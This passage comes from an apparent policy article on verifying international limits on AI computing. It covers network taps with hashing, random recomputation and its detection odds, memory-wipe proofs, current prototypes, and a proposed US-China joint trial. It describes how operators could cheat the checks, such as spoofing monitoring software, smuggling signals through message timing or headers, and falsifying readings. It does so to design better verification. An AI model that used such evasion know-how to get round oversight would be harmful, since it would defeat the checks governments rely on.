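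The bigger weakness is that the monitoring software ran on the inspected party's own machines, so a dishonest operator could change the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable". They also left open whether the method works for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because most of the computing involved is inference.

### Logging traffic without reading it

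A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps. Cankaya's design combines taps with recomputation, which means re-running a sample of the declared work on trusted machines.

1. A tap copies everything that passes between a group of chips and the outside world.
2. The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the data and from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct it.
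3. The hashes leave the site through an optical fibre that splits in two, so both governments receive the same ones. The operator calculates the hashes separately, to make sure that the tap sends out nothing else.
4. The operator stores the data and keeps a log of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
5. Later, the other government picks hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed set of machines inside its own data centre.
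6. These machines check the data against the hashes, repeat the work and compare the results.
7. Only a short verdict leaves the site.

The other government already has the hashes when it chooses its sample, so the operator cannot replace unfavorable data without causing a mismatch.

Neither government would have to trust the other's chips. The sealed area would hold at least three sets of machines, one each for the operator, the other government and a third party, and the verdict would leave the area only if all the sets agreed. Cankaya doubts that rivals could ever agree on a single trusted chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip just by changing the impurities in its silicon, and that this change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear laboratories faced a similar problem when they designed devices that would examine the radiation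 from a warhead and show inspectors only a pass or a fail. They managed to build trusted electronics only for very simple tasks.

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at a data centre's outer boundary would cost less than 0.01 percent of the centre's price. Taps on the much faster links between chips would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent and could record only samples of the traffic. Hidden signals are a harder problem than cost, because an operator could smuggle information past a tap in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway that would remove such signals, but it has not been built. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

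### Re-running one percent of the work

Suppose that a site's log for one month lists a million segments of work, and that the other government re-runs 1 percent of them, chosen at random. In 300 of the segments the operator was training a model but declared the work as inference. The chance that the sample misses all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

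1 − 0.99^300 = 0.951

| Segments in the breach | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

Even small breaches are likely to be discovered if they continue. An operator who cheats on 30 segments a month has a 97 percent chance of being caught within a year. Large sites also need no more checks than small ones to detect the same rate of cheating. If 1 percent of all segments are false, 300 random checks have the same 95 percent chance of catching at least one, whether the site ran a million segments or a billion.

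The calculation assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching the 300-segment breach falls to 78 percent. The calculation also assumes that the log is complete, since nobody can sample unlogged work.

### Honest work that does not reproduce

Computers round numbers off, so the order in which they add them can change the last digits. In the arithmetic most computers use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers at once, and the order can depend on how many requests it handles together. A tiny difference can make a model choose a different next word, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

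If 1 in 1,000 honest segments fails to reproduce, the monthly sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 mismatches even when nobody cheats. The breach of 300 segments adds 3 on average. But an honest month will produce 13 or more mismatches about 1 time in 5, so 13 mismatches are weak evidence of cheating. If the governments investigate only when there are at least 17, an honest operator will face an investigation about once in three years, but the chance of catching the breach will fall from 95 percent to 16 percent.

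Better reproduction restores most of the method's ability to detect a breach. If only 1 in 100,000 honest segments fails to reproduce, the governments can investigate as soon as they find two mismatches. They will catch the breach 82 percent of the time and investigate an honest operator about once in 18 years.

Cankaya thinks that AI computing can be repeated exactly if operators record the type of chip, the model's exact weights, how they divided the work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the extra logging is small. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a small model of about 4 billion parameters. Other researchers accept small differences and test statistically whether the declared model could have produced the answer.

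Some mismatches will remain because hardware fails and stray radiation can flip a bit, and the cause isn't clear from the mismatch alone. If governments dismiss every mismatch as a fault, one of them can cheat undetected, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants them to agree beforehand on a series of investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves open what those investigations should involve because that is partly a political question.

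### Proving that a machine holds nothing else

Checking the log does not rule out secret work alongside the declared work. One remedy is to make the operator wipe the machines and prove it. The inspectors send a short random key from which the machine must calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. They then ask for the contents of random locations and allow about a thousandth of a second for each answer, too little time to recalculate the numbers or fetch them from elsewhere. A machine that answers correctly has no room left for a secret model.

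Engineers at Amodo Design tested memory wiping on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Their paper, *Memory Wipes*, estimates that wiping the working memory of one unit of the newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. The engineers scaled this estimate up from their H200 measurements, and it corrects an earlier analysis. Wiping the disks as well could bring the total to more than 24 hours, because the test disk slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed after the first few gigabytes. A data centre could hardly shut down for a day at every inspection, so the engineers are considering partial wipes and layouts that keep disks apart from the chips.

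### Prototypes at the end of 2026

Amodo Design is also building a pilot that combines taps and recomputation on a rack of H200 chips, but it has not published results. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more demanding trial by the start-up Lucid Computing. Over 18 months, Lucid will install equipment on sixteen H100 chips in a working research cluster at a government-funded institute. The equipment is meant to prove where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they run. The institute's own team will attack it, following a test plan that Lucid does not review in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad. Lucid aims to estimate compute from power use with an error of 10 percent or less.

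*Fides* is an open-source program that tests similar methods on simulated data. In one demonstration, it detected a secret training step in all 20 trials by using a cryptographic proof instead of a sample. Simulation can reveal mistakes in the logic, but not whether someone could defeat the real device by physically tampering with it.

| Prototype | Equipment | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin: traffic alarm | Four A100 chips | Separated training from inference; caught one attempt at evasion |
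| Amodo Design: memory wipes | H200 server | 43 minutes estimated without disks, over 24 hours with them |
| Amodo Design: taps and recomputation | Rack of H200 chips | None published |
| Lucid Computing: attacked testbed | Sixteen H100 chips | None published |
| *Fides*: packet log and proofs | None; simulated data | Worked in simulation |

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove a statement about a calculation without revealing the data, could one day replace the sealed machines, but they are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words). That speed could be enough for a few hundred random checks, though the leading models are far larger.

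Lucid Computing cites Amodo Design's assessment that the field has made good progress on algorithms but much less on turning them into working systems. Amodo graded the security of the recomputation machines, the installation of taps, reporting, and physical security as "not on track", and work on attacks against recomputation systems as not yet begun. Lucid adds that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and calls its own project "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

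### How soon governments could rely on it

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that governments could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their forecast used pessimistic assumptions, including rapid improvement in algorithms and treaties that cover even secret military uses of AI. Verification would need special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where machines could examine confidential data. They were much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI weapons, which move around and are closely guarded by their owners.

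How soon verification hardware will be ready depends on how much effort goes into it, and small firms and non-profits are running the public projects of 2026. Some of the parts are already on sale, however, and demand is growing. In July 2026 staff at the main AI companies asked the American government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The hardware could plausibly be ready in five years if governments fund the work, but the prototypes give little basis for predicting a date.

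Researchers from the United States and China have started to work on the question together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November by the Safe AI Forum, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and ways for the two countries to develop methods that both trust. They write that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing with public authorities and industry. The paper does not commit either government to any action.

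Daley argues that better technology may not bring agreement closer, because the analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also draw other conclusions from the same data. Regular reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A government that fears this will restrict the data it hands over. The other side is then less certain of compliance, and domestic opponents cite the doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires still more access. Better AI speeds up both the withholding of data and the demands for access.

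Cankaya's design answers part of this objection, because the other government receives hashes and verdicts instead of data. But that government could still tell how busy the site is from the number of hashes, unless the tap adds dummy ones. Cankaya also sees an advantage in letting inspectors examine stored evidence with future software, since a cheater cannot know what that software will find. Daley considers this a drawback, because a government has to allow for everything a rival might one day infer from the stored evidence. Keeping the original data inside the operator's building, as Cankaya proposes, reduces this risk but does not remove it.

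Daley argues for the cycle from arms control history, not from measurements. Engineers can test how much a given instrument leaks, and Daley recommends doing so.

### Designing a joint trial

The United States and China could run a joint trial before agreeing on any limit. Both sides would need to know the exact size and content of the test workload, which is easier to arrange with AI than it was with nuclear tests. The two governments could train and run a public model on public data, so that the workload would contain no secrets and the operators could count every operation. Each government could host a cluster of several hundred chips, so that both countries would be inspected.

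Both sides would attach their own power meters, taps and recomputation machines to the same cables to compare readings of the same events, as in 1988. Two teams would analyse the data separately, because the four centres in the 1991 seismic test disagreed.

The trial would also have to include cheating, which the published practice inspections at chemical and biological sites lacked. A referee would randomly choose which periods contain a breach and tell only the operators. The breaches would include ordinary training, training with low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, and swapping one model for another. The referee would also add real hardware faults to some periods without a breach. Other engineers from each side would try to falsify the instruments' readings, as the institute's team will do in Lucid's testbed.

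The governments would have to agree on how to score a trial's results before anyone saw them. Otherwise either side could tighten the standard midway, as the United States did in the dispute over the yields of Soviet nuclear tests.

| Measure | Example of a rule to fix beforehand |
|---|---|
| Compute estimate | 95 percent of estimates fall within 10 percent of the true figure |
| Detection | Share of hidden breaches found, for each size of breach |
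| False alarms | Share of honest periods that end in an accusation |
| Warning time | Hours between the start of a breach and the alarm |
| Leakage | How much better analysts guess planted secrets with the data than without it |

Warning time belongs in the table because, as Daley points out, an alarm comes too late if the developer has already trained and copied a model.

A trial with more rounds can prove more. A method must catch 29 breaches in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 90 percent of them. To show at the same confidence level that it accuses honest operators less than 1 percent of the time, it must go through about 300 honest periods without a false alarm. The 1988 experiment had only two explosions, but a cluster can run hundreds of short tests in a few months.

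For the leakage test, the operators would plant facts in the workload, such as the size of the model or the days on which a run started and failed. Analysts from the other side would receive everything the instruments sent out, along with satellite images and other public information, and try to work out the facts. With ten possible models, a blind guess would be right 10 percent of the time, and any consistent improvement on that would measure the leak. A second attempt a year later with newer AI systems would test Daley's worry about stored data.

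Both governments would receive all the measurements and publish the scores, including failures, by a set deadline. Daley would let a panel that both governments trust keep sensitive attack methods secret but release its conclusions and their uncertainty. Setting the publication rule beforehand would make it harder for either government to withhold results, as the United States did with the Soviet yields.

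### Which disputes it could settle

The trial could test several assumptions by measuring how accurately compute can be estimated from power readings, how often rerunning honestly reported work gives a different result, and whether low-communication training can stay under a limit on network traffic. It could also show whether a foreign team can install its equipment without learning more than the agreed facts. If the two countries were close to an agreement and officials disagreed about one of these points, the result might decide the matter.

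Success on several hundred chips would not prove that the equipment works on a hundred thousand. The attacks would also be weaker than real ones, because a government would be unlikely to use its best methods of sabotage in front of a rival and could rehearse them in secret on a copy of the system. Since both governments would know where the clusters were, the trial would not test their ability to find an undeclared one.

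The trial cannot settle disputes that are not about measurement. A government could accept every score and still think a 5 percent chance of missing a breach is too high. The trial also cannot show that compute is the right thing to limit, since better algorithms get more ability from the same number of operations and some models improve by calculating for longer when answering. Daley raises a more basic problem. If the leading country expects a large enough lead to become permanent, giving others early warning would hurt it, so it has no reason to accept monitoring, however well the instruments perform.
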